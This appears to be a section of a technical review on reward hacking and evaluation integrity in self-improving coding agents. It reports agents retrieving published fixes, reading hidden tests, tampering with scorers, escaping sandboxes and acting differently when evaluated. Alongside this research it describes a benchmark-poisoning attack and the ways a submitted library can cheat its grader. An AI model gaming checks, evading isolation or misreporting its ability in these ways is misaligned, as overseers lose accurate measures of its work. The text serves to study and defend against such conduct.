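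The attack worked on some combinations of system and model. Where it did, the resulting agents wrote insecure code in all 30 attempts at ordinary tasks they had not seen before. Agents that evolved on a clean version of the benchmark never did so in 30 attempts. SICA and Hyperagents were vulnerable as released. The Darwin Gödel Machine became vulnerable only after the researchers changed the prompt used to propose its self-modifications, and then with only one of three models. The attack failed on Claude Sonnet 4.5 in that system but worked on it in the other two. A second kind of flaw spread less reliably, appearing in 15 to 43 of 48 attempts depending on the system.

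The original Darwin Gödel Machine prompt asks for general improvements instead of fixes for particular tasks, and this seems to have protected it by accident. But Roesner and Kohno changed systems and models at the same time, so they could not isolate the cause.

They then took one contaminated agent from each system and let it keep evolving on other benchmarks. The table gives the number of insecure solutions in 30 attempts afterwards.

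| Benchmark for further evolution | Modified Darwin Gödel Machine | SICA | Hyperagents |
|---|---|---|---|
| The malicious one again | 29 | 30 | 29 |
| A clean version of it | 28 | 30 | 30 |
| A general security benchmark with a relevant task added | 27 | 30 | 30 |
| One designed to penalise this particular flaw | 8 | 0 | 0 |

Only the last benchmark helped much, and designing it required knowing what the flaw was. Even then, the harmful component disappeared completely only from Hyperagents, while SICA kept a weaker, conditional version.

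Reviewers inside the loop gave uneven protection. SICA's committee of three language-model judges approved the harmful changes. Roesner and Kohno added a security reviewer in a single short run. It accepted the first harmful change because the benchmark seemed to require it, and half of the test solutions were insecure. It objected in the next round, after which all the test solutions were safe. Mentioning security in task names was not a dependable defence either.

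Provenance checks can detect an altered copy of a well-known benchmark, because its hash will not match the publisher's. They don't help if the attacker publishes a new benchmark, since the attacker is its genuine author and the hash and signature will be valid. Anyone who later became suspicious of the benchmark could still use a lineage graph to find every agent that had evolved on it, and the last version of each from before it did so.

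The same study found that both Hyperagents and the Darwin Gödel Machine gave the solving agent a code repository whose version history still contained the hidden tests and reference solutions. In early runs, Sonnet 4.5 retrieved them. A complete history helps the team trace provenance, but it also exposes the answers to the agent, so the agent should receive a copy of the repository without the history.

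### Marks that survive copying

If someone copies an agent's harness, runs it through another self-improving loop and sells the result under a new name, the log stays with the team that kept it. *What Survives Self-Evolution* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) tests whether a hidden mark inside the harness can show its origin after a language model has repeatedly rewritten the code.

Two published marks often failed to survive GEPA, a tool that rewrites prompts and tool code and keeps the versions that score higher. The text watermark KGW survived in none of 12 copies. AgentMark survived in five of 12, and was lost from the others mainly because GEPA stored its two files as one that would not load. When its code was moved into the agent's tool file, it survived in nine.

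Li and colleagues designed a mark to identify copies of an agent that searches for objects in a text-based household game. The harness contains a table of likely places for 61 types of object. When several places are about equally likely, a secret key decides the order in which the agent searches them. The owner can test a suspected copy by watching it play at least 40 games, without seeing its code. Deleting the table lowers the success rate from 88.2% to 83.6%, so a loop that selects for success would tend to keep it.

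The team tested copies whose lineage had rewritten the marked file at least once:

| Tool and rewriting model | Copies in which the owner could detect the mark |
|---|---|
| GEPA with Qwen3.6 | 34 of 35 |
| GEPA with Llama-3.3-70B | 7 of 7 |
| GEPA with gpt-6-luna | 6 of 8 |
| GEPA with gpt-oss-120b | 0 of 6 |
| ShinkaEvolve with Qwen3.6 | 15 of 20 |
| All | 62 of 76 |

False alarms occurred in one in 1,400 tests on programs that had never carried this mark. Detection succeeded in 34 of 36 cases after one accepted rewrite and in 28 of 40 after two or more.

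Whether the marked code survived depended most on how the model rewrote the program. gpt-oss-120b copied a few rows of the table and replaced the rest with a comment such as "same as original", and GEPA saved that abbreviated file as the new program. Selection gave little protection when each decision rested on only three games, which is far too few to detect a five-point difference in the success rate. In those runs, accepted edits destroyed or changed the marked code 29 times, and about 30 would be expected from the models' rewriting habits alone.

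Qwen3.6 lost or changed one version of the table in 52.5% of rewrites. A code comment that truthfully explained where the table came from reduced this to 23.3%, and an instruction to keep the table reduced it to 11.4%. The explanation had no detectable effect on gpt-6-luna. A provenance note is therefore easy to lose if it is in a file that the loop can edit. STOP's written limits were lost in a similar way when later rewrites "simplified" them away.

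The mark offers little security against a determined copier. Someone who knows the scheme can shuffle the tied entries with no measurable loss, and asking the rewriting model for more general code removed the key in 75–100% of rewrites. A missing mark therefore does not show that an agent is original. Finding the mark shows that the harness descends from the owner's, but does not show which tests or training examples shaped the agent.

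### Finding, excluding and rolling back

Removing a bad item is harder than deleting one record. Zhou and colleagues cite a case in which an agent copied a malicious skill (a stored procedure it can reuse) into new skills, so the harmful content remained after someone removed the original. *Privacy Protection in Self-Evolving Personal Agents* (2026) tested several kinds of removal in four recorded histories of an agent's memory. The results below were measured five updates after the removal.

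| Action | Unwanted content still recoverable | Task success |
|---|---|---|
| Keep everything | 100% | 100% |
| Delete only the source record | 100% | 100% |
| Delete the source and all its descendants | 0% | 0% |
| Delete the same number of records at random | 0% | 0% |
| Rebuild the memory without the source | 0% | 100% |

Deleting records by lineage and deleting them at random both removed all 12 initial records, so the experiment gives no evidence that the lineage identified the right ones. It does show the downside of treating every descendant as contaminated. Rebuilding removed the contaminated content and kept the agent useful, but a team can rebuild only if it has saved the original inputs and the order in which they arrived. For model weights, that means keeping earlier checkpoints and the training data for each round.

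A provenance record does not show that the material it describes is correct. An accurate record would have shown that the model's own program wrote the "at most" answer keys, but the keys would still have been wrong. Approval does not guarantee correctness either. Zhou and colleagues report that in EvoMap, a network where agents share more than 1.5 million stored items, over 84% of the approved items had passed only tests that checked nothing.

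Records also fail if the loop can write to them. An agent that edits a test and then updates the stored hash leaves no visible fault in the graph. Agent 114 could corrupt the tool log that its own code wrote, but not the Darwin Gödel Machine's archive. The service that runs each step should write the record to append-only storage.

None of these studies ran the same self-improving loop with and without provenance tracking, so they do not measure how much tracking alone reduces gaming. A log that nobody consults would probably have little effect, because it does not change which candidate wins. Any direct effect would have to come from a rule that uses the provenance graph, such as refusing to train on an example that descends from a hidden test. A fair trial of such a rule would need a comparison run that discards the same number of examples at random, because shrinking the training set could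 itself change the result.

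## Audits of agents that looked up the solution

Several teams have read logs of coding agents' runs to find out how often the agents copied a published solution instead of working out their own. Most of these teams audited benchmarks. Agents in a loop that trains on similar tasks can also copy solutions, and those solutions then affect the next version of the model.

### Why already fixed bugs leak

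In SWE-bench and similar benchmarks, the agent receives a real project's code as it was just before the developers fixed a bug, and is asked to repair that bug. The developers' own tests then check the repair. The tasks are realistic and come with an oracle, but the developers' fix was public before the benchmark existed.

The project's history may still contain the solution. Git, which most projects use to track versions, stores each saved state of the code as a *commit*, and a branch is only a named pointer to a commit. *Coding or Cheating?* (Gui, 2026) explains that resetting a project to an older commit moves the pointer but leaves the later commits in storage until a separate clean-up removes them. A folder that appears to hold the code from 2019 can therefore also hold the fix from 2020.

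Later releases of the package include the fix too, and an agent may find one already installed or download one. The project's website usually shows the repaired code and the discussion that led to it. A model may also reproduce the fix from its training data, and restricting file or network access cannot prevent that.

### Cursor's audit

Cursor sells a coding tool and has its own coding model, Composer 2.5. In 2026 it built an auditing agent to read 731 runs of Claude Opus 4.8 Max (the model at its highest effort setting) on SWE-bench Pro. Jain reports in *Reward hacking is swamping model intelligence gains* that 63% of the successful runs had retrieved the fix. Opus found it on the web in 57% of all runs and in the project's history in 9%.

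The auditor saw the task and the full record of the run, but not whether the run had passed, so the result could not influence its verdict. Jain gives no error rate for the auditor.

Cursor then replaced each project's history with a single commit, blocked the network except for approved sources of software packages, and ran the benchmark again. It did the same for SWE-bench Multilingual, which covers nine programming languages.

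| Model | SWE-bench Pro, standard | SWE-bench Pro, restricted | Drop on Pro | Drop on Multilingual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.8 Max | 87.1% | 73.0% | 14.1 points | 9.1 points |
| Composer 2.5 | 74.7% | 54.0% | 20.7 points | 7.5 points |
| Opus 4.6 Max | – | – | under 1 point | 0.3 points |

Cursor has a commercial interest in how people compare coding models, and Jain recommends private benchmarks such as the company's own. But Cursor's own model had the largest drop, a result the company would be unlikely to invent.

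The drop depended on the settings as well as the model. On SWE-bench Multilingual, Opus 4.8 lost 3.8 points at high effort and 9.1 at maximum effort. GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 lost between 1.1 and 3.8 points. Jain also notes that agents made more attempts when the prompt told them to work without stopping.

Cursor restricted the history and the network together, so the results do not show how much each restriction contributed. Its copies of the tasks also predated a correction that removed later history from SWE-bench's environments, so the 9% figure may not apply to teams with newer copies.

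### Copied fixes that the agent did not need

Opus 4.8 apparently did not need to copy the fix on roughly three-quarters of the tasks where it did so. It passed about 637 of the 731 tasks (87.1%) and copied the fix on 63% of those, or about 401. The restrictions lowered its score by only 14.1 points, or about 103 tasks.

A more direct comparison gives a similar result. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (Dan, Da and colleagues, 2026), a revision of the benchmark, mentions a model that had copied solutions word for word from GitHub on 351 tasks it solved. With GitHub blocked, the model still solved 237 of those tasks, about two-thirds. It would probably have failed some of the other 114 on a second attempt even with GitHub available, because agents do not solve exactly the same tasks every time.

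The restricted scores also overstate ability if the model remembers the fixes, a limitation that Dan and colleagues acknowledge.

Scores can also be too low when tests demand details that the instructions omit, as the Pylint test described earlier does. On one SWE-bench Pro task, no agent had passed until the researchers added the missing detail to the instructions, and then all five systems they tested passed. Without that detail, copying the published fix may be the only dependable way to pass. Dan and colleagues found that an unstated requirement was the main defect in 141 of the 731 tasks.

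Broken tasks could account for a good part of Cursor's 14-point drop. Opus 4.8's restricted score of 73.0% is close to the rough 70% ceiling implied by OpenAI's count of broken tasks. Nobody has checked how many of the tasks it no longer solved under the restrictions were broken.

### Changing the network and the instructions separately

Ludwig, Ahmad and colleagues (2026), in *Shortcutting the Fix*, ran the experiment that Cursor's audit lacked. They removed later commits from every container and varied the network and the prompt independently. The standard prompt neither allowed nor forbade looking up a solution. The other prompt added a rule that agents must build their own solution and must not use the project's published code, future commits, memorised solutions or local caches.

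DeepSeek-V4-Flash, GLM-5.3-Flash and Qwen3.8-Flash-Next each attempted the 300 tasks of SWE-bench Multilingual three times under each condition. The cells give their results in that order.

| Prompt | Network | Runs with an attempted shortcut | Runs that passed with a shortcut's help | All runs that passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Open | 61%, 85%, 90% | 36%, 64%, 72% | 81%, 88%, 90% |
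| Standard | Closed | 59%, 83%, 91% | 15%, 19%, 26% | 71%, 75%, 77% |
| With the rule | Open | 14%, 10%, 14% | 3%, 3%, 6% | 73%, 75%, 77% |
| With the rule | Closed | 14%, 9%, 13% | 3%, 3%, 7% | 73%, 75%, 79% |

Closing the network made shortcuts less successful but hardly changed how often agents tried them. The rule sharply reduced attempts even with the network open. This fits the earlier finding that a ban explicitly naming the use of public labels worked, while a general warning about invalid gains did little.

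The table also confirms that agents often copied fixes they did not need. Qwen passed with the help of a shortcut in 72% of runs, but closing the network lowered its pass rate by only 13 points.

With the network closed and the history removed, most of the remaining successful shortcuts probably came from memory. The rule cut these shortcuts from 15–26% of runs to 3–7%, yet no model's score fell by more than a tenth of a point. The models may have been able to solve those tasks without relying on memory. But the judges identified the use of memory largely from what a model wrote as it worked, so the rule may also have made models stop mentioning what they remembered.

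Ludwig and colleagues used the three models they were testing as judges and decided each case by majority vote. In a sample of Qwen's runs, the judges agreed with human reviewers on 87.8% of attempts and 82.3% of successful shortcuts. Agreement was lower under the rule in some conditions, and came mostly from cases where both found nothing, so the low rates in the last two rows are less certain than the high rates above them.

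On DeepSWE, a set of 113 original tasks, 56% to 89% of runs under the standard prompt included an attempted shortcut, but at most 7.7% passed with the help of one. Reporting only attempts would make DeepSWE look nearly as compromised as SWE-bench Multilingual, but the attempts would go unnoticed in an audit that looked only at scores.

These rates do not measure intent. A programmer who meets a bug in a public library will sensibly check whether a later version fixes it, and an agent given the standard prompt has no instruction to do otherwise. Some cases are harder to excuse, such as one Jain describes in which an agent obtained the hidden test files and wrote the expected error message into its code. Even there, the record shows only what the agent did and the reasons it gave, which may be incomplete.

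### Searching where there is nothing to find

In *Coding or Cheating?*, Gui tried to remove every copy of the answer. The 20 tasks came from a private collection based on the Linux kernel, the video software FFmpeg and the compiler project LLVM. Agents had no network access, read-only files and a version history with no later commits. Eight models attempted each task three times, and Gui reports Claude Opus 4.8 separately as a baseline.

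Nearly every model still searched for the answer. Gui sorts the searches by how far they went beyond normal work:

- looking for later commits in the project's history, or trying to fetch them from the web;
- reading Git's internal storage for commits that no branch points to;
- searching the rest of the machine for a newer copy of the code or the hidden tests.

Models usually tried to solve the task themselves first and searched for an existing solution when they got stuck. In one run, a DeepSeek model trying to fix a fault in how Linux unloads a networking module wrote that the task looked like a benchmark and that the fix might still be in the copied project. It searched the project's history, the network and the disk, found nothing, and returned to its own plan. A GLM model repairing a video decoder remembered that a fix existed and tried to download it. When that failed, it worked out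 a repair from the code.

All of these are attempts, since the environment contained no answer, and the study does not measure how often such searches would succeed elsewhere. Its tables record only whether a model used each kind of search at least once in three tries, so they do not give a rate per run. MiniMax-M3.1-Flash searched on nine of the ten FFmpeg and LLVM tasks. Kimi K2.7 had one entry, for inspecting installed packages on a task about a broken build, which Gui considers ordinary engineering.

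Gui concludes that harder problems drew more attempts. The two tasks with no attempts had some of the lowest difficulty scores. But the difficulty score measures how much the reward varied between repeated runs, so a task that every run failed would score low. A high score therefore indicates a task near the edge of what the models can do. The 20 tasks were also all chosen to be challenging, so there is no easy group for comparison.

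Gui found no improper searches in 60 runs of Opus 4.8 and writes that earlier problems with Claude models "have been resolved", but Cursor found the same model copying fixes from the web in more than half of its runs. Cursor's audit used public tasks, an open network and the highest available effort setting. Any of these could explain the difference, but Gui's conclusion is too broad given Cursor's result.

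### Whether training taught the habit

Gui argues that searching for the solution is a "learned shortcut" that models picked up from training environments that leaked the answer. The study involved no model training, so this remains a hypothesis. Models could also have learned it from the many examples in their training data of programmers checking a project's latest version before fixing a bug.

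Simple arithmetic shows how a leaky environment could teach it. Suppose a loop fine-tunes a model on its successful runs, and the model then looks up answers as often as its training examples did. Let $a_t$ be the share of runs in round $t$ that look up the answer, $s_L$ the success rate of those runs, and $s_H$ the success rate of honest ones. Among the successes, lookups outnumber honest solutions by $a_t s_L$ to $(1-a_t)s_H$, so

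$$\frac{a_{t+1}}{1-a_{t+1}} = \frac{a_t}{1-a_t}\cdot\frac{s_L}{s_H}$$

On a hard task, lookups might succeed 90% of the time and honest attempts 10%. Each round then multiplies the odds of a lookup by nine:

| Round | Runs that look up the answer | Score | Honest success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 18% | 10% |
| 2 | 50% | 50% | 10% |
| 3 | 90% | 82% | 10% |

The score more than quadruples even though the model gets no better at programming. If honest attempts also succeed 90% of the time, the share of lookups stays at 10%. Leaks therefore do the most damage on hard tasks, which are also the tasks a team most wants its model to learn from.

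The same equation suggests why the habit could persist in a sealed environment, where searching is no longer rewarded but isn't penalised either. A model that searches, finds nothing and then solves the task itself, like the GLM model with the video decoder, still succeeds. If searching doesn't lower its success rate, $s_L = s_H$ and the share of searches doesn't change. If the wasted time reduces its successes by a tenth, the odds of searching take about seven rounds to halve.

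Real models may learn more or less than this. In EleutherAI's *Investigating reward hacking*, which used about 750 coding problems and 26 types of exploit, the researchers found it harder than expected to produce reward hacking with reinforcement learning. They suspect that Qwen 3 models tend not to generalise reward hacking from one coding problem to another, whereas the GPT-OSS models did so much more readily after fine-tuning. But *supervised finetuning on low harm reward hacking generalises* reports that training on minor cases led to gaming that required serious harm and evading oversight. A direct test of Gui's hypothesis would train one copy of a model on leaky tasks and another on sealed versions of them, then compare how often each searched afterwards.

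### How Xiaomi cleaned its training tasks

Xiaomi's *MiMo-V2.6* (2026), a report on two models trained mainly on coding tasks, describes a large attempt to keep solutions out of reinforcement learning. In early experiments, the team had seen its model fetch published fixes and install newer releases to read their code. It responded at several points:

1. **Before reinforcement learning**, it trained the model on corrected examples. In each one, the model identifies its faulty reasoning, revises that step and continues from the task description.
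2. **In each environment**, it deleted later history, build logs, leftover patches and caches that could contain the solution, and isolated the container from the network. The instructions also banned retrieving existing solutions.
3. **Before each environment went into use**, a separate agent searched it for remaining leaks. The team fixed what the agent found and repeated the search until it found no working exploit in any environment.
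4. **During training**, the team audited runs for new shortcuts, and a grading model set the reward to zero when it confirmed that a run had depended on a leaked answer.

The zero reward does more than withhold credit. The training method compares 16 attempts at the same task, and an attempt's *advantage* is its reward minus the group's average:

$$A_i = R_i - \bar{R}$$

Training makes an attempt's actions more likely if its advantage is positive and less likely if it is negative. Suppose four of the 16 attempts pass, two of them by copying. The average reward is 0.25, so each copied solution has an advantage of +0.75, the same as an honest one. After the grader sets the rewards for the copied solutions to zero, the average falls to 0.125. The honest solutions then have an advantage of +0.875 and the copied ones −0.125, so training discourages the copying. But an attempt that searches for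 the solution without finding it, then solves the task honestly, keeps its full reward.

Confirmed cases stayed below 2% of runs throughout the final training of both models. This is encouraging, but there was no comparison run without the safeguards, and the 2% includes only cases the grader confirmed. Each training step used about 25,000 runs, so if the figure applied to all of them, there could have been up to 500 copied solutions per step.

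The closest thing to a controlled test compared training with and without the online grader. Models trained without it increasingly hid errors, relaxed checks and changed settings to suit the evaluation. But the grader also ranked honest solutions by quality, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of punishing leaks.

Evidence from outside the company is less favourable. Gui tested the smaller model, MiMo-V2.6-Flash, and recorded searches on four of the ten FFmpeg and LLVM tasks. Gui also cites a 2026 post by Vals.ai whose title begins *Two-Thirds of MiMo v2.6's Coding Tasks Leak the Answer*. Still, the training taught the models more than copying. The larger model's score rose from 58.4% to 72.6% on DeepSWE, where shortcuts seldom helped the models that Ludwig and colleagues tested.

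### Lower rates in the newest models

In December 2026, news reports described a sharp divide between developers in how often their models reward-hack. The seven models with the lowest rates all came from OpenAI and Anthropic. The figures come from the Frontier Hazard Tracker, a set of 17 benchmarks by the AI security company Gray Swan. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the tracker's reward-hacking test has 25 scenarios in 11 environments and repeats each variant five times.

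| Model | Developer | Rate of reward hacking |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Grok 4.7 | SpaceXAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google DeepMind | 62.8% |

The rates for the Claude models and Grok come from a Ukrainian news report, InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026).

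The gap between the top and bottom of the table is far too large to be due to chance, but the order at the top is uncertain. If each scenario has only one variant, 0.8% is one run out of 125, and 4.1% is about five.

Gray Swan's test also covers different behaviour from the earlier audits. It counts tampering with the scorer, crossing a boundary, and reaching a goal in a way that defeats its purpose. In one example, an agent that had to free up space in a shared store deleted a large file that another team was still using. A model could do none of these things and still look up a published bug fix if its instructions don't forbid it.

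Evidence on looking up fixes hints at an improvement. In Cursor's tests on SWE-bench Multilingual, the drop at maximum effort grew from 0.3 points for Opus 4.6 to 4.3 for Opus 4.7 and 9.1 for Opus 4.8. Dan and colleagues later tested Opus 5 with the network open, and only 32 of 642 runs contacted a code-hosting website. In 25 of those, the agent downloaded the project that the task came from.

That 5% is much lower than the 57% Cursor found for Opus 4.8, but the studies used different harnesses and counted different actions. Dan and colleagues had also repaired or removed the faulty tasks, and Opus 5 solved 99.4% of the rest with the network closed, so it seldom needed to look up a solution. Testing whether newer models are less likely to do so would require running them under Cursor's standard and restricted conditions, on tasks hard enough that they often fail.

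A low average rate is also weak evidence about the worst case. InternetUA describes a July 2026 incident in which a group of OpenAI agents broke out of a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models and datasets, while looking for the answers to a cybersecurity evaluation. Jain warns that models may behave differently when they infer that they are being evaluated, which is a problem for all such tests. The DeepSeek model in Gui's study recognised the benchmark and searched harder, but another model might search less, which would make its measured rate lower than its rate in ordinary use.

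## Isolating code execution and the grader

A model may behave well in one test and badly in the next, so a team also needs limits that hold whatever the model tries. A sandbox sets such limits, but people use the word both for protecting the host (the machine and network where the code runs) from the code and for protecting the score from the agent.

A design can protect outside systems from the agent's code but fail to protect the grader. Suppose the sorting agent works in a well-sealed virtual machine with no network, but the grader is in the same folder as the library. The agent can't damage anything outside the virtual machine, but it can edit the grader to print ten. Conversely, if the grader runs on a remote machine while the agent's code runs on an engineer's laptop with full permissions, the agent can't edit the grader but can delete the engineer's files.

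### OpenAI's 2021 sandbox

Codex, an early OpenAI model, wrote Python functions from short descriptions. In *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (2021), Chen, Tworek and colleagues tested it on the 164 problems of HumanEval, which average 7.7 tests each. At 200 attempts per problem, an evaluation required running 32,800 programs that nobody had read.

Their sandbox relied mainly on gVisor, a program that stood between the generated code and the host's operating system, and on firewall rules that blocked all network connections except those that controlled the experiment. The team wanted to stop generated programs from changing the host or network, remaining there after a run, reaching sensitive resources, or sending data out, but none of these goals involved protecting the score.

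The Codex sandbox's goals were reasonable in 2021, because Codex only produced the text of a function and could not explore the machine that would later run it. An agent in a current loop can list files, read scripts and run commands before it submits anything, so a sandbox with the same goals would not protect the agent's score from tampering.

### What each layer limits

Programs open files, start other programs and use the network by making *system calls* to the *kernel*, the core of the operating system. A flaw in how the kernel handles a call can give a program control of the whole machine, so several layers of isolation work by changing which kernel handles the calls.

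| Layer | What it limits | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Process permissions | Files and processes that the code's user account can touch | A grader that runs under the same account; kernel flaws |
| Container | The files, processes and networks that the code can see | The host's kernel, which the container shares |
| User-space kernel, such as gVisor | Direct contact with the host's kernel | Any file placed inside the sandbox |
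| Virtual machine | The code gets its own kernel and simulated hardware | Flaws in the software that simulates the hardware; any file placed inside |
| Blocked outbound network | Downloading answers and sending data out | Answers already inside; any permitted service |
| No credentials | What the code could do on other systems | Systems that need no password |
| Resource limits | Processor time, memory, disk space and running time | Anything the code can do within the limits |
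| Fresh environment for each run | Files and processes left by earlier runs | Gaming within a single run |

gVisor's *Security Model* explains how the user-space kernel works. When a program makes a system call, a component called the Sentry intercepts it and carries out the request with its own code. The Sentry can make only a restricted set of calls to the host, and a separate process manages the files. An attacker who crafts a call to trigger a bug in the host's kernel therefore reaches the Sentry instead. But a program inside gVisor can still read and write the files that its container includes. If the answer key is one of them, gVisor will let the agent open it.

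gVisor also leaves some jobs to other layers. It relies on the host to limit resources and on separate rules to control the network. Google Cloud's *GKE Sandbox*, the documentation for a service that can use gVisor, recommends resource limits on every sandboxed container so that a faulty or malicious program can't starve its neighbours. In a loop that rewards speed, limits also protect the score, because one candidate could otherwise slow down the candidates running beside it.

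A blocked network usually has exceptions because agents often need to install packages. Each permitted service is a possible way out of the sandbox. If several runs can write to the same service, they may also use it to communicate, so each run should get a read-only copy of the packages it needs.

Current systems combine most of these layers. *Externalization in LLM Agents* (2026), a review of agent design, describes coding agents that run each task in a separate cloud sandbox with its own copy of the files, network restrictions and resource quotas. The security company Straiker describes a stricter arrangement for its own evaluations, in which every attempt starts with a new virtual machine, storage volume, network identity and set of credentials. The machine that runs the agent holds no long-lived passwords or keys to the official evidence store. This would protect both the host and the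 records, but Straiker's own description includes no test of how well the system works.

### How strong the boundaries are

*AI Code Sandboxes* (Andronchik and Lokhmakov, 2026) compares five products for running AI-generated code, using their default settings on one Linux server. Three of the products used microVMs, which are small virtual machines that start quickly. Andronchik and Lokhmakov counted the different system calls each product made to the host while running a simple command, and checked how many of 14 kernel features associated with past attacks a program inside the sandbox could reach.

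| Type of isolation | Different system calls to the host | Risky features within reach, out of 14 |
|---|---|---|
| MicroVM (three products) | 5–22 | 7–12 |
| gVisor | 33 | 5 |
| Ordinary container | 57 | 11 |

The microVMs made the fewest kinds of call, but gVisor left the fewest risky features within reach. A reachable feature is not necessarily exploitable. Andronchik and Lokhmakov give no overall ranking, and they excluded attacks on the software that controls the sandboxes. Their figures therefore concern how well the host is protected and provide little evidence about whether an agent could alter its score.

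Maintenance varied more than the choice of isolation technology might suggest. The developers of the underlying isolation software usually had a fix ready when they disclosed a flaw, but the products built on it took from zero to more than 471 days to adopt new versions.

Late updates are a risk because agents can exploit published flaws. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) built a benchmark of 18 container-escape scenarios, each inside a hardened virtual machine so that a successful escape would do no harm. AISI's *Can AI agents escape their sandboxes?* reports that advanced models told to escape reliably got out of containers with common configuration mistakes. No model in those early tests solved the hardest scenarios, and every successful escape used a flaw that was already public. Models succeeded more often when they had more compute, which is a concern for loops that run for days.

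*Quantifying Frontier LLM Capabilities for Container Sandbox Escape* (2026) advises developers to assume by default that an ordinary Docker container is insufficient. Stronger models have appeared since those tests. In April 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview escaped from a restricted environment and reached the internet after researchers told it to try, according to Tech Newsday's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos model escapes test sandbox during testing* (2026).

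### A separate grader, step by step

Protecting the score requires a second boundary, between the place where the agent works and the place where grading happens. For the sorting library, the process could run like this:

1. **Work.** The agent writes the library in environment A, which contains the visible tests but no hidden tests, reference solution or later project history.
2. **Stop.** A controller, which runs outside both environments, ends every process in A so that nothing can change the library during the next step.
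3. **Export.** The controller copies out `sorting.py` and nothing else. The agent's versions of the tests, the test runner's settings and any installed packages stay behind. The controller records the file's hash.
4. **Rebuild.** A different machine starts environment B from a stored image. The controller adds the hidden tests and a grader, and checks their hashes.
5. **Grade.** The grader runs the exported library on the hidden tests, without network access.
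6. **Return.** The controller sends one limited result to the loop, such as "accept" or "reject". Detailed logs go to people outside the loop.
7. **Destroy.** The controller deletes both environments, and the next candidate starts from clean copies.

Much of the protection comes from the export step. If the controller copied the whole folder, an altered settings file could make the clean test runner skip the hard tests. AI Engineer's *Sandboxes and execution isolation* recommends writing down exactly what may enter a sandbox, what may leave, what it may consume and what remains after it ends, then collecting evidence that each rule holds. For example, a team could plant a fake settings file in A and check that it never reaches B.

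This approach suits tasks that end in a file. It is harder to apply when the agent must configure a server, because the result is the state of the whole machine. The grader then needs a copy of that machine or has to inspect it from outside, and either option exposes the grader to more material that the agent has modified.

The controller must also be out of the agent's reach. STOP's sandbox setting was within reach because it was in code that the model could rewrite. Inspect, AISI's framework for testing models, has a safer layout because it runs outside the sandbox and sends commands into it (AISI, *The Inspect Sandboxing Toolkit*). AISI acknowledges that an agent might one day try to attack Inspect through the data the sandbox returns, so this boundary also needs testing.

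If a controller outside the sandbox made the calls to the model, the sandbox could also do without a network connection. In *DreamBench-SWE* (2026), a benchmark for software agents, the agent program runs inside the container and needs the network to contact a hosted model. The container's files do not include the hidden oracles or reference solutions, and the run stops if the isolation is unavailable. But only an instruction in the prompt forbids the agent to use the network for anything else.

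### Submitted code still runs beside the tests

Moving the grader to a clean machine does not fully separate it from the submission. A Python test usually imports the submitted code and calls its functions:

`assert sort_list([3, 1, 2]) == [1, 2, 3]`

The library and the test then share one process, with the same memory and permissions. A library written to cheat could search that memory for the expected answer, return an object that compares equal to everything, or end the process with a success exit code before any test has run. This could all happen inside environment B, even after a clean export.

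A safer grader uses two processes. The *runner* contains the submitted library and receives one input at a time. The *checker* holds the expected answers and runs under a different user account or in a different container. For the test above:

1. The checker sends the text `[3, 1, 2]` to the runner.
2. The runner calls the library and sends back text, such as `[1, 2, 3]`.
3. The checker confirms that the text is a list of three numbers, compares it with the stored answer, and records a pass or a failure.

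The expected answer never enters the runner, so the library can't find it there. The library also can't replace the comparison, because that happens in a process it can't alter. If the runner stops early, the checker receives no answer and records a failure. The checker should also do any timing, since a program that measures its own speed can report a false time.

The checker has to treat everything it receives as plain data, because some formats for saving Python objects can run code when a program loads them. That would let the submission run code inside the checker. The checker also needs strict rules about what counts as an answer. STOP's impossible accuracy came from predictions in an unexpected shape, and running the same comparison in a separate process would have given the same wrong result.

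Graphics processors need extra care. In the KernelBench exploit described earlier, an empty kernel earned credit for an answer that PyTorch had left in memory. The grader could avoid this by running the submitted kernel before computing the reference answer, or by running the two on different processors. Software isolation alone may not be enough. Google Cloud warns against letting sandboxed workloads take turns on one graphics processor, because the hardware does not fully isolate them.

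Many real tests do not fit the two-process design easily. A test may check how several internal functions interact, or which error a function raises, and the team would have to rewrite it as an exchange of inputs and outputs. If that takes too much work, the team can still run the submission and its tests together in environment B. Changes the agent made earlier will not carry over to the clean machine, but the team should trust a pass less.

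### The result is also a way out

The submitted library must be given the hidden inputs to sort, so it could leak them to the agent. If the loop receives full error messages, the library could raise an error containing the input, and the next version of the agent could read it.

Returning less information slows this down. With 20 hidden tests, a separate pass or failure for each can carry up to 20 bits, a total score from 0 to 20 at most $\log_2 21 \approx 4.4$ bits, and a single "accept" or "reject" at most one bit.

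A grader that returns only pass or fail can still reveal one bit per submission. A library could deliberately fail if the first hidden input begins with an even number, and the agent would learn that fact from the rejection. Over 1,000 submissions, the agent could learn up to 1,000 bits, enough for 125 characters of plain text. Even a secure, isolated grader therefore needs the same limit on the number of queries as the statistical methods described earlier. The time a grader takes can also reveal information, so the controller could return every result after a fixed delay.

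### What isolation costs

The slowdown depends mainly on how often the code calls the kernel. gVisor (2021) published measurements from the Chinese company Ant of a system call that does almost nothing, so nearly all the time is spent on interception. The call took 62 nanoseconds on ordinary Linux and 830 under gVisor with hardware support, about 13 times as long. With an older interception method, it took 6,249 nanoseconds.

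These differences are large in relative terms but small for many coding tasks. At those rates, a test suite that made a million system calls would take about 0.8 seconds longer under the faster version of gVisor. According to gVisor's guidance, work that mostly uses the processor has little or no overhead, while programs that constantly use files or the network slow down more. gVisor's *Performance Guide* attributes some of the overhead to the design and some to parts that its developers can still improve.

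Containers can also slow programs noticeably. *Sandlock* (2026) presents a tool that confines programs with Linux's own permission features and tests it on Redis, a database that handles many small requests. In Docker, Redis reached about 76% of its unconfined throughput, and the slowest 1% of requests took roughly three times as long. Under Sandlock, those requests took 0.51 milliseconds, compared with 0.49 without confinement. Sandlock's developers ran the test themselves on one workstation, and a database under heavy load is an unfavourable case for Docker.

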